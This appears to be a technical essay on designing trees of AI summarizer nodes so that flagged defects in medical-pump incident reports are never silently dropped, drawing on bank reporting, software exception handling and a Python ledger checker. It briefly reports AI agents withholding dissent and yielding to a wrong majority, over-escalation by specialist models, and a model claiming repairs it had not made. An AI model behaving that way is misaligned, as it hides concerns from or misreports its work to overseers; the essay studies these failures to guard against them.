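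A tree for incident reports can use a lower threshold than a child abuse hotline, because a false alarm about a pump mostly wastes an engineer's time, while an unfounded abuse report can put a family through a traumatic investigation. But in both cases, a lower threshold creates more reports to review. If the pump maker moves from a 2% to a 5% false-alarm rate, it needs about two and a half times as many engineering hours, or flags will go unread.

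### Banks and the "crying wolf" problem

US banks have a similar duty to report possible money laundering. They must report every cash transaction above $10,000, but criminals split their deposits to stay under that limit. Since 1996, banks have therefore also had to file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, whenever a transaction looks suspicious to them. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), banks and other businesses filed 4.3 million of these reports in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million, or about 13,000 a day, in fiscal year 2025.

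The economist Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled how a mandatory reporting system can be overwhelmed by its own reports. A bank sees how suspicious a transaction looks but can never be certain that it is money laundering. It can only report the transaction or stay silent, so the government doesn't learn how suspicious the bank was. The government fines the bank if it later proves that an unreported transaction was money laundering, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

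A simplified version with invented numbers shows what follows. Suppose 1% of transactions are money laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. A transaction with a high signal then has an 8.3% chance of being money laundering, and one with a low signal about 0.11%. Suppose also that filing a report costs the bank $100 and that the government has a 10% chance of uncovering money laundering that the bank did not report. The expected cost of silence is the chance of money laundering, times the chance of discovery, times the fine. The bank then behaves as follows:

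| Fine for an unreported case | What the bank reports | Chance that a reported transaction is money laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Below $12,000 | Nothing | No reports |
| $12,000 to $892,000 | High signals only | 8.3% |
| Above $892,000 | Everything | 1% |

In the last row, the bank reports every transaction, so the government knows no more than it did before the bank looked. The fine was meant to draw out more information, but the government learns less than it would with a smaller one.

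Takáts proposes lower fines, and a fee for each report so that banks take account of the attention it uses up. He also concludes, surprisingly, that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes, because the government investigates those crimes harder and failing to report them is already riskier for the bank.

As evidence, Takáts notes that fines and reports both rose in the United States, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, while money laundering prosecutions fell and estimates of the amounts laundered stayed stable. Regulators had also begun to complain of "defensive filing", where banks file reports to protect themselves. When FinCEN (2025) issued guidance on reporting, including on a bank's decision not to file, a senior Treasury official was still warning against "overwhelming the system with noise".

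More pressure does not always lower quality, though. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections and found that inspections led them to file more reports, not just more low-quality ones. This fits the middle range of Takáts's model, where a bank that had been doing too little starts to look harder.

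The strongest defence of filing in bulk is that a report can become useful long after someone files it. Investigators searched FinCEN's database of these reports and other financial records more than 63.9 million times in fiscal year 2025. That year, 11.7% of the investigations opened by the criminal division of the US tax agency started from filings of all kinds, most of them suspicious activity reports. These figures don't show what share of the 4.8 million reports anyone ever used, but they show that a weak report can matter once an investigator has a name to search for. Similarly, reports 212 and 2,907 each describe a single odd event that an engineer might reasonably set aside, but together they suggest a defect.

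A designer can accidentally give a leaf model the same incentive to over-report that fines give a bank. A prompt may warn that missing a defect would be catastrophic without mentioning false alarms, or the designer may choose between prompts by counting only the defects they miss. Either approach favours a leaf that flags everything. Reports from Takáts's bank cannot convey how suspicious a transaction was, but a flag can include a severity and the passage that prompted it, so readers can still sort the strong flags from the weak ones when there are too many.

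### Flags that nobody raises

The opposite failure, in which a node doesn't raise a flag it should have, is harder to see because it leaves no trace in the ledger. Sometimes the model overlooks the problem, but experiments in 2026 also found models that had reached a different view and did not state it.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, had teams of agents solve problems in which each agent held some private clues. In every round, each agent posted an answer for the others to see and also gave a private answer, which the researchers told it nobody else would see. The researchers counted dissent as withheld when an agent posted the majority's answer even though its previous private answer differed from the majority's.

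Their mathematical model shows when a team can recover from a wrong majority. Suppose nearly all the agents are wrong and a few are right. Let c be how often a dissenting agent withholds its view, a the chance that an agent withholding its view also privately adopts the majority's answer, and γ the net rate at which open dissent leads agents to the correct answer. The correct minority grows only if (1 − c)γ > ca, or equivalently c < γ/(γ + a). With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the team settles on the wrong answer if dissenting agents withhold their views more than about 55% of the time.

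Agents withheld less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. Models that reason before answering also withheld less, but they more readily adopted the majority's view in private, and they mostly shared evidence for their own answer. Withholding was more common when a private clue was weak compared with what everyone already knew. Report 2,951 would be a weak clue of this kind, one odd event among reports of flat batteries and cracked screens.

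A private answer does not prove what a model "really" believes, as the researchers acknowledge. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked inside the models instead. They asked questions with an unstated middle step. For example, naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands requires identifying Spain, a word that appears nowhere in the conversation. After the model had answered correctly, three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Between 8% and 90% of the tested agents gave in, depending on the model.

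Ni and Zou then decoded the models' internal activity at the moment they gave the wrong answer. In three of the four models, the original middle step was still detectable well above the level of an unrelated control. In the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, it was barely detectable until the researchers hid the model's own earlier answer. So a model can state the majority's answer while still representing a premise that contradicts it. (This is weaker than showing that it holds a contrary belief, and an earlier attempt to read the models' preferred answers directly had failed.)

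Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when the researchers hid that answer. This result comes from one small model, but it is directly relevant to tree design because it suggests that an agent holds its position better when it can see that it has already taken one.

Leaves in the pump example work alone, which protects them from this pressure. If a designer has several models discuss each batch, or shows each leaf what the others found, every model should first read the documents on its own and write its flags into the ledger. Discussion can then add flags but cannot prevent them. A middle node needs the same protection because it reads sixteen summaries, most of which describe nothing unusual. It should record any concern before it starts to write an overall account.

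### When one concern decides everything

Splitting the search for problems among specialists can have the reverse effect. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tested eight models on 2,400 workplace requests based on real incident reports from fields such as aviation and emergency management. The model had to comply with each request, refuse it or escalate it to a higher authority. Over-escalation means escalating a request that the model should have complied with or refused.

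| Arrangement | Average over-escalation | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model decides alone | 3.79% | 59.13% |
| One specialist checks policy, hidden harm and oversight, then a final model decides | 15.75% | 59.93% |
| Three specialists check one of these each, then a final model decides | 28.27% | 55.48% |

Escalations increased, but accuracy did not. When only one of the three specialists recommended escalation, Mistral-Small-24B followed that recommendation 69.8% of the time and Qwen-2.5-32B did so 56.6% of the time. Mistral followed a lone recommendation to comply only 0.2% of the time, but the pattern varied by model, and Llama-3.2-3B did so 80.5% of the time. The exact rates may not carry over to other systems, because all three specialists were assigned to look for risks and the models were fairly old by late 2026.

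Letting several specialists flag the same report adds to the problem. Suppose three specialists read every pump report, each has a false-alarm rate of 2%, and any of them can raise a flag. If their errors are independent, the combined false-alarm rate is 5.9%, and the number of false flags rises from 82 to 241. The chance of catching a given defect also rises, from 83% to more than 99%. Real models tend to make similar mistakes, so both increases would be smaller.

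For most of the models, a simple majority vote among the specialists would have produced fewer unnecessary escalations. But in a tree, a majority vote would discard every concern that only one node noticed. The medical systems described earlier had a similar problem, since they sometimes suppressed a correct minority view. It is better to separate raising a flag from acting on it. The final models in *DiscernBench* had to turn three opinions into one decision, so a lone concern could either determine that decision or disappear. A sticky flag can stay open without changing anything else, so the root can report that 4,000 incidents look routine and that one flag about a door latch is waiting for an engineer.

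### Writing the standard

Severity tiers let a designer use a low threshold where a miss would be dangerous and a higher one elsewhere. For the pumps, the tiers might look like this:

| Tier | What the report describes | When to flag it |
|---|---|---|
| High | The pump delivered a dose other than the one set, or could have | Always, unless the report itself establishes an ordinary cause |
| Medium | The display, battery or alarm misbehaved, but the dose was right | When the usual causes do not explain it |
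| Low | Damage or a handling error with no effect on the pump's working | Only when something about it is new |

The tier should reflect how bad the problem would be if it were real, and a separate field should record how likely it is to be real. If a node combines the two in one score, it can rank an unlikely but lethal defect alongside trivial ones without dropping anything. A leaf that classified report 2,951 by the broken latch, for example, would put it in the low tier, but it belongs in the high tier because the pump ran too fast.

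The standard should be explicit enough that two readers would apply it the same way. The high tier's instruction could read: "Flag any report in which the pump may have delivered the wrong dose, even if details are missing, you don't know the cause, or you don't think a defect is likely." Including a few borderline reports, each with the correct decision, would help more than adding further description. Because the pediatricians were so inconsistent, the designer should also run the same borderline reports through the leaves several times, in different batches, and check whether the answers change.

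The designer can then measure the false-alarm rate on old reports whose outcomes engineers already know. Among 400 ordinary reports, a rate of 2% would produce about 8 false flags and a rate of 5% about 20. If that is more than the engineers can handle, the company can hire more of them or raise the threshold for the lower tiers. It should not limit how many flags each leaf can raise, because defects are not evenly distributed, and a leaf with two real defects and a limit of one could not report the second.

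Finally, a node should face no penalty for a false alarm raised in good faith. Under section 11172 of the California Penal Code, mandated reporters have no civil or criminal liability for the reports the law requires of them. Other people who report are liable only if they knew that a report was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. In a tree, the penalty could be criticism in a leaf's prompt for earlier false alarms, or a score based on the share of its flags that engineers confirm. A leaf can get a perfect score by flagging only the most obvious defect.

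This is compatible with Takáts's proposal to charge for reports, because a small charge on every flag does not penalize a node for being wrong. The charge can be a little extra work, such as quoting the passage that prompted the flag and stating in a sentence what might be wrong. This discourages reflexive flagging and allows a check for recklessness. If the quoted words do not appear in the source document, a program can detect that at once and send the flag back to the leaf for correction, while keeping the faulty version on record.

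## Passing flags upward: lessons from exception handling in software

Once a leaf has raised a flag, the system has to get it to someone who can decide on it. Programmers have long faced a similar problem. A program consists of functions, pieces of code that call one another, and an error may occur in one function that only a function far above it can deal with. Many languages record such an error in an exception, which passes upward from function to function until one of them handles it.

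### How an exception travels

Suppose the pump maker has a program that averages the delivery rates in its reports. A function called `main` calls `average_rates`, which calls `read_rate` once for each report. One report gives the rate as "12O", with the letter O where a zero should be. Python's *Errors and Exceptions*, a chapter of the programming language's official tutorial, sets out the rules for what happens next:

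1. `read_rate` cannot turn "12O" into a number, so it raises an exception. The exception has a type, here `ValueError`, and a message with details.
2. Python abandons the rest of `read_rate`, which returns no number, and passes the exception to `average_rates`.
3. If `average_rates` has a handler for `ValueError`, meaning code that the programmer wrote for this case, Python runs it and the program carries on from there. Nothing about the error reaches `main`.
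4. Without such a handler, Python abandons `average_rates` too and tries `main`. Suppose `main` has a handler, but only for missing files. It does not match.
5. No function is left to try, so the program stops. It prints the error with a traceback, a list of the functions that the exception passed through.

Most of these steps have a counterpart in a summarization tree.

| Exception in a program | Flag in a tree |
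|---|---|
| A function raises it | A node raises it, usually a leaf |
| It passes to the calling function | Software copies it to the node above |
| A handler for its type ends its journey | Someone with authority closes it, but the record continues upward |
| If nobody handles it, the program stops with an error | If nobody closes it, the final report shows it as open |

The most useful feature of exceptions is that they pass upward by default. Even if the programmer of `average_rates` never thinks about bad numbers, the exception still goes up, whereas a warning in summary prose reaches the top of the tree only if each node repeats it.

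Python's tutorial also advises programmers to catch only the types of exception they intend to handle and to let unexpected ones pass upward. When a handler has to catch everything, the usual pattern is to log the exception and raise it again. A middle node can likewise add its assessment to a flag and send the flag on.

### An exception replaces the result

The tree must not copy step 2. When `read_rate` raises an exception, it returns no value. If leaf 14 did the same, it would pass up its flag about report 212 but no summary of the other 15 reports.

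At the 2% false-alarm rate used earlier, more than 70 of the 256 leaves would raise at least one flag and return no summary. Nearly all of the 16 middle nodes would then receive a flag and stop as well, and the company would get no report. To get a report, its staff would have to handle flags as early as possible, whether or not they had looked into them. A node that raises or receives a flag therefore has to pass it up together with a complete summary.

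Stopping can be dangerous in ordinary software too. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost after its software failed to convert a number into a smaller format and nothing handled the resulting exception. William Kahan, the main designer of the standard for floating-point arithmetic, has argued that the standard's default policy of noting the problem and continuing to calculate would have prevented the loss.

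### Flags that stay set

Floating-point arithmetic is how computers calculate with fractions and with very large or small numbers. The standard that governs it, IEEE 754, comes from the engineering association IEEE (2019) and defines five exceptional conditions:

- an invalid operation, such as the square root of a negative number;
- division by zero;
- overflow, when a result is too large to represent;
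- underflow, when it is too close to zero;
- an inexact result, which needed rounding.

Each condition has a default result and a status flag. For example, taking the square root of −4.2 gives a special value called NaN ("not a number") and sets the flag for invalid operations, and the program then continues. Oracle's *Exception Handling Objectives* (2016) quotes the standard's aim for the arithmetic "to continue to function on a computation as long as possible".

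These flags are sticky. According to the GNU manual for the C language, they remain set until the program explicitly clears them. A programmer who expects a calculation to be exact can clear the inexact flag, run the calculation, and test the flag once at the end, no matter how many operations it involves.

The mechanism is very simple. As Oracle's *Detecting Exceptions* (2015) explains, the company's SPARC processors keep two flags for each condition. The current flag describes only the last operation, and the accrued flag describes everything since the program last cleared it. The processor updates the accrued flag with a logical OR:

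accrued = accrued OR current

If 1 means "set", then 1 OR 0 is 1, so a later operation without problems cannot erase an earlier warning. In the terms used for trees, the retention rate is 1 at every step. But 1 OR 1 is also 1, so the flag is the same after one overflow as after a million, and it doesn't record where any of them happened.

For the pump maker, a single sticky "wrong dose" bit would reliably reach the root but be nearly useless there. Report 212 would set the bit, and reports 2,907 and 2,951 would leave it unchanged. An engineer who saw it would have 4,096 reports to search. Programmers who have the same difficulty can test the flags at different points in a program to narrow down the location, but Oracle's *Locating an Exception* (2016) warns that this can take many tests and slow the program considerably.

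A log can supply the missing details. The log described in Oracle's *Using libm Exception Handling Extensions to Locate an Exception* (2015) records the type of exception, the address of the instruction that caused it and the chain of functions that led there. To keep the log short, the software leaves out messages it treats as redundant, and in most programs it records only the first exception of each type. That suits a programmer looking for one bug, but in the pump example the same rule could record report 212 and omit report 2,907, which corroborates report 212.

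Handling one exception can also erase the sticky flags set by earlier ones. On x86 processors, the operating system that Oracle describes clears the accrued flags before it runs a handler for a floating-point exception, and the flags are lost unless the handler preserves them. In Oracle's example, a program causes an underflow and then an overflow, for which it has a handler. When the program is compiled in one particular way, its final status report omits the underflow.

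*Proposed Consistent Exception Handling for the BLAS and LAPACK* (Demmel, Dongarra and colleagues, 2022) redesigns error handling for two widely used linear algebra libraries without relying on the flags, because some of the work may run on a graphics processor that gives no access to them. The flags also miss bad inputs, because adding 3 to an existing NaN gives another NaN without setting a flag.

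Their design relies partly on that second behaviour, since a NaN usually spreads to every result that depends on it. A NaN works like a warning written into the summary, and it can fail in a similar way. Under the 2008 version of IEEE 754, taking the larger of 3 and a NaN could return 3, which hid the problem. The 2019 revision added maximum and minimum operations that always pass the NaN on.

Finally, a program doesn't have to test its status flags, and if it never does, it will print its results as if nothing had gone wrong. In a summarization tree, the final report should show the flags whether or not anyone asks for them.

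### Several errors at once

Sixteen leaves working in parallel may raise several flags at once, but until version 3.11 Python could pass only one exception upward at a time. *PEP 654* (Katriel, Selivanov and van Rossum, 2021), the proposal that changed this, lists cases where errors were lost. If several functions failed while a program was shutting down, Python re-raised only the last error. The testing tool pytest reported only the first error when several clean-up steps failed. Under either rule, middle node 12 could send up only one of its two flags about pumps that ran too fast.

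Python's solution is the exception group, which holds any number of exceptions and can contain other groups. This forms a tree whose leaves are single exceptions and whose internal nodes mark where the program gathered several and sent them on together. Each exception keeps the traceback of its own path up to that point, and the group keeps the traceback of the path they then shared. Python adds steps to a traceback but never removes any, and a flag's history should grow the same way.

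Programmers handle exception groups with a new keyword, `except*`. Each handler takes the types it names, and Python re-raises the rest. Katriel and colleagues considered this essential because otherwise "it is too easy for user code to inadvertently swallow exceptions".

Suppose three leaves under middle node 12 raise exceptions. Reports 2,907 and 2,951 produce two of type `WrongDose`, and report 3,030, about an unreadable screen, produces one of type `ScreenFault`. The node has a handler only for screens:

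```python
try:
    run_leaves()
except* ScreenFault as found:
    order_new_screens(found)
```

| Step | What the handler takes | What remains in the group |
|---|---|---|
| The group reaches node 12 | Nothing yet | `WrongDose` 2,907, `WrongDose` 2,951, `ScreenFault` 3,030 |
| Node 12's handler runs | `ScreenFault` 3,030 | `WrongDose` 2,907, `WrongDose` 2,951 |
| Python re-raises the rest, and the root has a handler for `WrongDose` | Both `WrongDose` exceptions together | Nothing |

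Those two errors survived without the programmer of node 12 having to think about wrong doses. An ordinary broad handler could have ordered a new screen and cleared all three errors.

Python also requires every `except*` handler to name a type. The handler cannot use `return`, `break` or `continue` to exit early, because handling one error in a group is not supposed to affect the others. A summarization tree needs the same protection, so that closing a flag about a screen has no effect on a flag about a dose.

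A tree should depart from the design in other respects. The root's handler runs once for both `WrongDose` exceptions. Katriel and colleagues decided against running it once for each because they expected programs to react the same way to any number of errors of one type. They reasoned that recovery that depends on the details should happen before the errors are grouped. But the two pump reports describe different defects, so each needs its own decision even if someone links them as similar.

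Like a single exception, an exception group replaces the result, and an exception disappears once a handler catches it. `asyncio.gather`, an older Python function for running parallel tasks, is closer to what a tree needs in one way, because it can return errors in the same list as the successful results, so one failure does not discard the other results. However, the caller then has to check the list for errors, because Python no longer passes them up automatically. Software copies a ledger upward automatically, without relying on any node to do it.

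Many programs contain a broad handler, `except Exception`, which catches almost everything. If used carelessly, it can still discard every error in an exception group. The designers considered exempting groups from it to prevent such accidents, but gave up the idea because some developers felt strongly that the handler should keep catching almost everything.

### Keeping the original error attached

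Handling one problem can lead to another. Suppose middle node 12 looks into report 2,951 and finds that the pump's service record is missing. If it sends up only "service record missing", the higher layers receive a clerical problem instead of the warning about a possible overdose.

Python prevents this with chaining. When a new exception occurs inside a handler, Python attaches the original exception to it, and the error message shows both. A programmer can also write `raise ... from ...` to state that one error directly caused another. But `raise ... from None` switches chaining off, so only the new error appears.

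Attaching an original error to a later one does not guarantee that the right handler will run. Katriel and colleagues describe a fault in Python's tool for temporary folders. If a program failed while using such a folder, and Python then failed to delete the folder, it passed up the deletion error with the original error attached. The handler for the original error did not run, because Python checked only the type of the outer exception, which was the deletion error. The maintainers solved this by making the clean-up code ignore its own errors, so deletion errors are now deliberately discarded.

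A tree can avoid that choice. The missing service record should get its own flag, linked to the flag for report 2,951, and the ledger should keep both as separate entries. Otherwise, a search for open wrong-dose flags could miss one recorded only as an attachment to another flag.

Often a node only needs to comment on a flag. Python lets programmers add notes to an exception on its way up, and the error message prints them below the original text in the order they were added. Similarly, a node that rates report 2,951 as less serious than it looks can add a note to that effect without changing what leaf 185 wrote.

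### Losing an error by accident

Python programmers can discard an exception without meaning to. A `finally` block contains clean-up code, such as a command to close a file, which runs whether or not an error has occurred. If the block contains a `return` statement, the function returns normally and Python discards any exception that was on its way up.

Katriel and Coghlan (2024) report in *PEP 765* how often this happens. Katriel searched the 8,000 most downloaded Python packages, about 121 million lines of code, and found 203 statements that leave a `finally` block early. Of these, 46 were in tests that used the pattern on purpose. Of the other 157, 149 (95%) were clearly wrong and 8 seemed correct. The pattern was about twice as common in a random selection of packages, at 4 per million lines.

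Katriel reported the current errors to the maintainers of 73 packages. Of the 40 who responded within two weeks, 35 agreed that there was a problem and 2 thought the code was correct. Style guides and code-checking tools had already discouraged the pattern, and Python's compiler has warned about it since version 3.14.

The software around a tree's nodes can have the same fault. If a model's reply is garbled or late, that software might substitute a blank summary and an empty ledger so that the run can finish. All flags from below that node would vanish without any model or person deciding anything about them.

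### Empty handlers

The Java language comes closest to having a no-silent-drop rule. Some of its exceptions are "checked". If a function calls code that might raise one, it must either handle the exception or declare that it may pass it on. Otherwise the compiler, which turns the source code into a program that can run, rejects it. But the compiler does not judge what a handler does, so this is enough to satisfy it:

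```java
try {
    journal.recoverSegments();
} catch (IOException ex) {
}
```

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) describes code in HDFS, a system that stores files across many computers. The code restores users' data from a record of recent changes. If the restore fails, the error handler is empty, so the program continues and users can lose data without any warning.

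The researchers studied 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five large data systems: HDFS, Cassandra, HBase, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. All but Redis are written in Java. Of these failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that they cut off all or most users or lost their data. In 44 of the catastrophic failures (92%), the software detected and signalled a non-fatal error but then handled it wrongly. The same was true of 25% of the less serious failures.

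| What went wrong | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| The handler was empty or only wrote to a log | 25% |
| The handler caught too many types of error and shut the system down | 8% |
| The handler contained a note such as "TODO" | 2% |
| The handler was wrong in a way that any test of it would have exposed | 23% |
| The handler had a more complex fault | 34% |
| The cause was not wrong error handling | 8% |

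The "TODO" line accounts for one failure, which left jobs hanging on a cluster of 4,000 machines. The user reported having to log in to each machine to clear it up.

Logging an error did not help much either. All but one of the handlers that ignored an error had logged it. In HBase, for example, a fault interrupted the splitting of a large table after the system had removed the old part's records but before it had created the new parts. The handler only logged "split failed", and the data was lost. Logs are also hard to read. When the researchers reproduced 73 of the failures with as little activity as possible, the median failure still produced 824 log messages.

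The study also includes the opposite mistake, overreacting to an error. A computer with faulty memory reported that almost every block it read from HDFS was corrupt. The system accepted these reports without checking and marked the blocks as beyond recovery, which made them unavailable to everyone. In a tree, a faulty leaf might flag all 16 of its reports. The other nodes should pass those flags on without treating them as established facts.

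The 92% comes from a sample of failures, which leaves out all the errors that handlers dealt with correctly, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't show how often handlers fail. To see how common bad handlers were, the researchers built a program called Aspirator that searches for handlers that are empty, contain "TODO" notes, or shut everything down on too broad a range of errors. Of the 36,745 handlers it examined in nine systems, about 1.2% ignored an error in a way that the researchers classed as a bug or bad practice. The true share of empty handlers is higher, because Aspirator skipped some kinds that rarely matter. Even so, a fault found in a small minority of handlers caused a quarter of the catastrophic failures.

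Programmers' comments inside the handlers explain some of this. One in HBase read "Will never happen", but the error could happen, and ignoring it could have lost data. Another, in the CloudStack system, read "Why this can happen? Ask God not me." The researchers also found five empty handlers in Aspirator's own code, which they had written only to make it compile.

### The dispute over checked exceptions

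Critics of checked exceptions point to handlers like those five. The compiler requires a handler when the programmer is busy with something else and may not know what to do about the error, so the programmer writes an empty one. The error is then harder to find than if the language had required nothing, because an unhandled exception at least stops the program and prints a message. Declaring the exception instead can mean changing every function above, so some programmers declare that a function may raise any exception, which gives callers no information. Later languages such as C# and Kotlin left checked exceptions out. One developer who received Aspirator's warnings objected to the whole idea, writing "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception".

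Defenders reply that without the rule, programmers would overlook many errors. Yuan and colleagues' results give them some support. In all but one of the catastrophic failures that involved error handling, the developers had checked for the error. The one unchecked error was in Redis, which is written in C, where the compiler doesn't require the check. Earlier studies of file systems had found many unchecked errors. The researchers give two likely reasons for the difference, which are Java's rule and that people who build distributed systems expect things to go wrong. Developers also confirmed or fixed 143 of the 171 problems that the team reported, and rejected 17.

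Both sides are partly right. The compiler can make sure someone notices an error, but it can't make anyone think about it. A second program can then catch the crudest evasions. Aspirator took less than 15 seconds per system, and fixing what it finds would have prevented a third of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems. It could not recognize handlers that did something plausible but wrong, and these caused more than half of the catastrophic failures.

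Cassandra's record suggests that passing exceptions upward is a better approach. Its developers passed the vast majority of exceptions up to functions at the top of the program, which handled them. Aspirator found only 4 bugs or bad practices in Cassandra's 4,365 handlers, compared with 212 in CloudStack's 6,786. Cassandra also had the lowest share of catastrophic failures, with 2 of its 40 sampled failures being catastrophic, compared with 21 of 41 for HBase. This is only a correlation, and Cassandra has no central machine whose failure can stop all the others, which probably explains part of the gap.

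Java also makes it easier to ignore a checked exception than to pass it on. Ignoring one takes only an empty catch block, while passing it on may mean editing a whole chain of functions. A tree with a ledger reverses this, because software passes every flag on automatically and a node must record a reason to close one. A node could still write "will never happen" as its reason, so someone also has to check the reasons.

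## The flag record and the rule a program can check

Software can carry a flag upward without a model's help only if the flag has a fixed form. This is the record that leaf 185 might create for report 2,951, about the pump with the broken latch:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | L185-1 |
| Originating node | Leaf 185 |
| Source passage | Report 2,951, second paragraph, first three sentences |
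| Originator's words | "Pump ran faster than set after a battery change. Display was correct. Door would not close." |
| Severity | High |
| Likelihood | Low |
| What would settle it | Run the same pump with the door open and measure the rate |
| Who may decide | A pump safety engineer |
| Status | Open |
| History | Raised by leaf 185, 3 March, 09:14 |

### Why each field is there

The identifier lets a program recognize the flag at every layer, even if its wording changes between summaries. Software should issue it, because if two leaves both named their first flag "f1", a program would treat the two as one. Drug safety reporting has a similar rule. ICH (2013), an international body that harmonizes drug regulation, requires in its reporting guide that each report have a worldwide identifier that nobody may change when forwarding it. An organization that forwards a report must put its own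 identifier in a different field, and another fixed field shows whether a regulator or someone else sent the report first.

The originating node lets an engineer see at once when many flags come from one faulty leaf.

The pointer to the source passage should be exact, so that a reader can check the flag without searching for the passage. In ReadingMachine, which extracted claims from 152 documents on industrial policy, references give only the author and year. Morrissey notes that tracing one claim can therefore bring up several passages, and suggests linking each claim to its place in the source.

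No later node may rewrite the originator's words or change the first severity rating. It can only add a note to the history.

The next two fields record what would settle the matter and who may decide it. They correspond to the prerequisite and the owner in the blockers that Sun and colleagues studied. Without them, a reader at the root learns that something may be wrong but not what to do about it. Software should fill in who may decide from the designer's table, which lists one role for each severity tier, because a node that could edit this field could enter itself as the decider.

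A flag's status can only be open or closed. A third value such as "noted" would let a node set a flag aside without giving a reason.

The history is append-only, so nodes can add entries but can't change or delete them. US rules for electronic records in drug and device regulation contain the same requirement. They require time-stamped audit trails, and the text in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, reads "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information." A related rule for laboratory studies, quoted in FDAnews' *Audit Trails Remain Critical Defense During FDA Inspection*, requires any change to an automated data entry to leave the original entry readable and show the reason, the date and the person responsible. A closed flag needs the same details, plus the evidence.

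### The rule and its proof

Let In(v) be the flags that node v receives from its children, together with any it raises itself. Let Out(v) be the flags it sends up. The no-silent-drop rule has two conditions:

1. Every identifier in In(v) is also in Out(v), either open or closed.
2. Every closed flag in Out(v) has a reason, a decider and evidence.

If every node meets the first condition, the root's output contains every flag that any node ever raised. The proof is by induction from the leaves up.

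A leaf v has no children, so In(v) is the set of flags v raised. By condition 1, all of them are in Out(v).

*Higher nodes.* Suppose the claim holds for each child of v, so each child sends up every flag raised at or below it. In(v) combines the flags the children send with those v raises, so it contains every flag raised at or below v. By condition 1, Out(v) does too.

Every node is at or below the root, so the root sends out every flag. By condition 2, each closed flag has its reason, decider and evidence attached.

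The argument holds for any number of layers, but only if every node complies. If middle node 12 drops the flag for report 2,951, that flag never enters In(root). The root can then satisfy the rule without it, so a designer who checks only the final step will miss the dropped flag.

The proof also assumes that identifiers are unique and that each parent receives everything its children sent. A network fault that loses one ledger breaks the guarantee, just as a model error does.

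### The checker

A short program can test each node's output before the next node sees it. This version is in Python:

```python
def check(children, raised, out):
    expected = dict(raised)
    for ledger in children:
        expected.update(ledger)

    problems = []
    for flag_id, old in expected.items():
        new = out.get(flag_id)
        if new is None:
            problems.append((flag_id, "missing"))
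            continue
        if new["original"] != old["original"]:
            problems.append((flag_id, "original fields changed"))
        if new["history"][:len(old["history"])] != old["history"]:
            problems.append((flag_id, "history changed"))
        if new["status"] == "closed":
            for field in ("reason", "decider", "evidence"):
                if not new.get(field):
                    problems.append((flag_id, "closed without " + field))
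        elif new["status"] != "open":
            problems.append((flag_id, "unknown status"))

    for flag_id in out.keys() - expected.keys():
        problems.append((flag_id, "unknown identifier"))
    return problems
```

The program builds In(v) from the children's ledgers and the node's own flags, then looks up each flag's identifier in the node's output. If it finds the flag, it checks that the original fields are unchanged, that the new history begins with the old one, and that any closure is complete. The node's output goes up to the next layer only if the program finds no problems.

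The program must read the children's ledgers from the software's own stored copies, and the node's own flags from a log that the software writes when the node raises them. If the program relied on the node to list what it had received, a node that overlooked a flag could leave it out of both that list and its own ledger and still pass.

In one example, a node has three children. Child A sends flags f1 and f2, child B sends f3, and child C sends none. The node raises f4, and its output lists f1, f2 and f4.

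| Set | Contents |
|---|---|
| In(v) | f1, f2, f3, f4 |
| Out(v) | f1, f2, f4 |
| In In(v) but not in Out(v) | f3 |

The checker reports f3 as missing and rejects the output. If the node then lists f3 as closed but gives no reason, decider or evidence, the checker rejects that too. Suppose that on the third attempt the node gives "covered by f1" as the reason, itself as the decider and child B's summary as the evidence. This version of the checker accepts the output, even if f1 concerns a different pump.

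Child C has no flags, but it should still have to send an explicit empty ledger. If the program treated a missing ledger as an empty one, it would handle "no answer" as "no flags". When no ledger arrives, the program should run C again before it runs the parent.

### What it costs

Flag records take little storage. At the 2% false-alarm rate used earlier, the pump example produces about 85 flags. If each record takes about 1,000 characters and the software keeps a copy at each of the three layers, the ledgers take up about 255 kilobytes in total.

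Space in the models' context windows is more limited. At 250 tokens per record, a middle node with five or six flags has to read fewer than 1,500 extra tokens, but the root has to read about 21,000. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the root's total rises to 52,000. A model usually needs only the identifier, the severity and a line of description, which might come to 2,500 tokens for 85 flags, and it can request a full record when necessary.

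Retries can add far more overhead than either if each model has to write out the whole ledger. Suppose a model copies each flag correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. A middle node with five flags then passes the check on 95% of attempts. The root, with 85 flags, passes 43% of the time and needs more than two attempts on average. With 208 flags, it passes 12% of the time and needs about eight attempts.

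In the better design, software copies the ledger and the model writes only the changes, such as "add this note to f1" or "close f2 for this reason". The model then cannot drop f3 by failing to copy it. The checker is still worth running because the copying software can have bugs.

Morrissey arrived at a similar division of labour when ReadingMachine kept losing citations, but some losses remained. Each proposed edit had to quote the sentence it would replace, and the model sometimes misquoted it, so the program could not find the place to edit. Morrissey thinks this is why the final text had only 137 citations, although 152 documents had supplied claims. Changes to a ledger should therefore refer to flags by identifier and never by quoted text.

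### When a node keeps failing

After a rejection, the software can send the node the list of problems and ask for another attempt. It must then run the checker again rather than rely on the model's account of what it fixed. In ReadingMachine, some groups of claims, called themes, were too large for the model to summarize within its output limit. When Morrissey asked the model to reorganize them, it repeatedly returned the same failing themes. He then required it to explain its repairs, but it sometimes described repairs and still left the themes unchanged.

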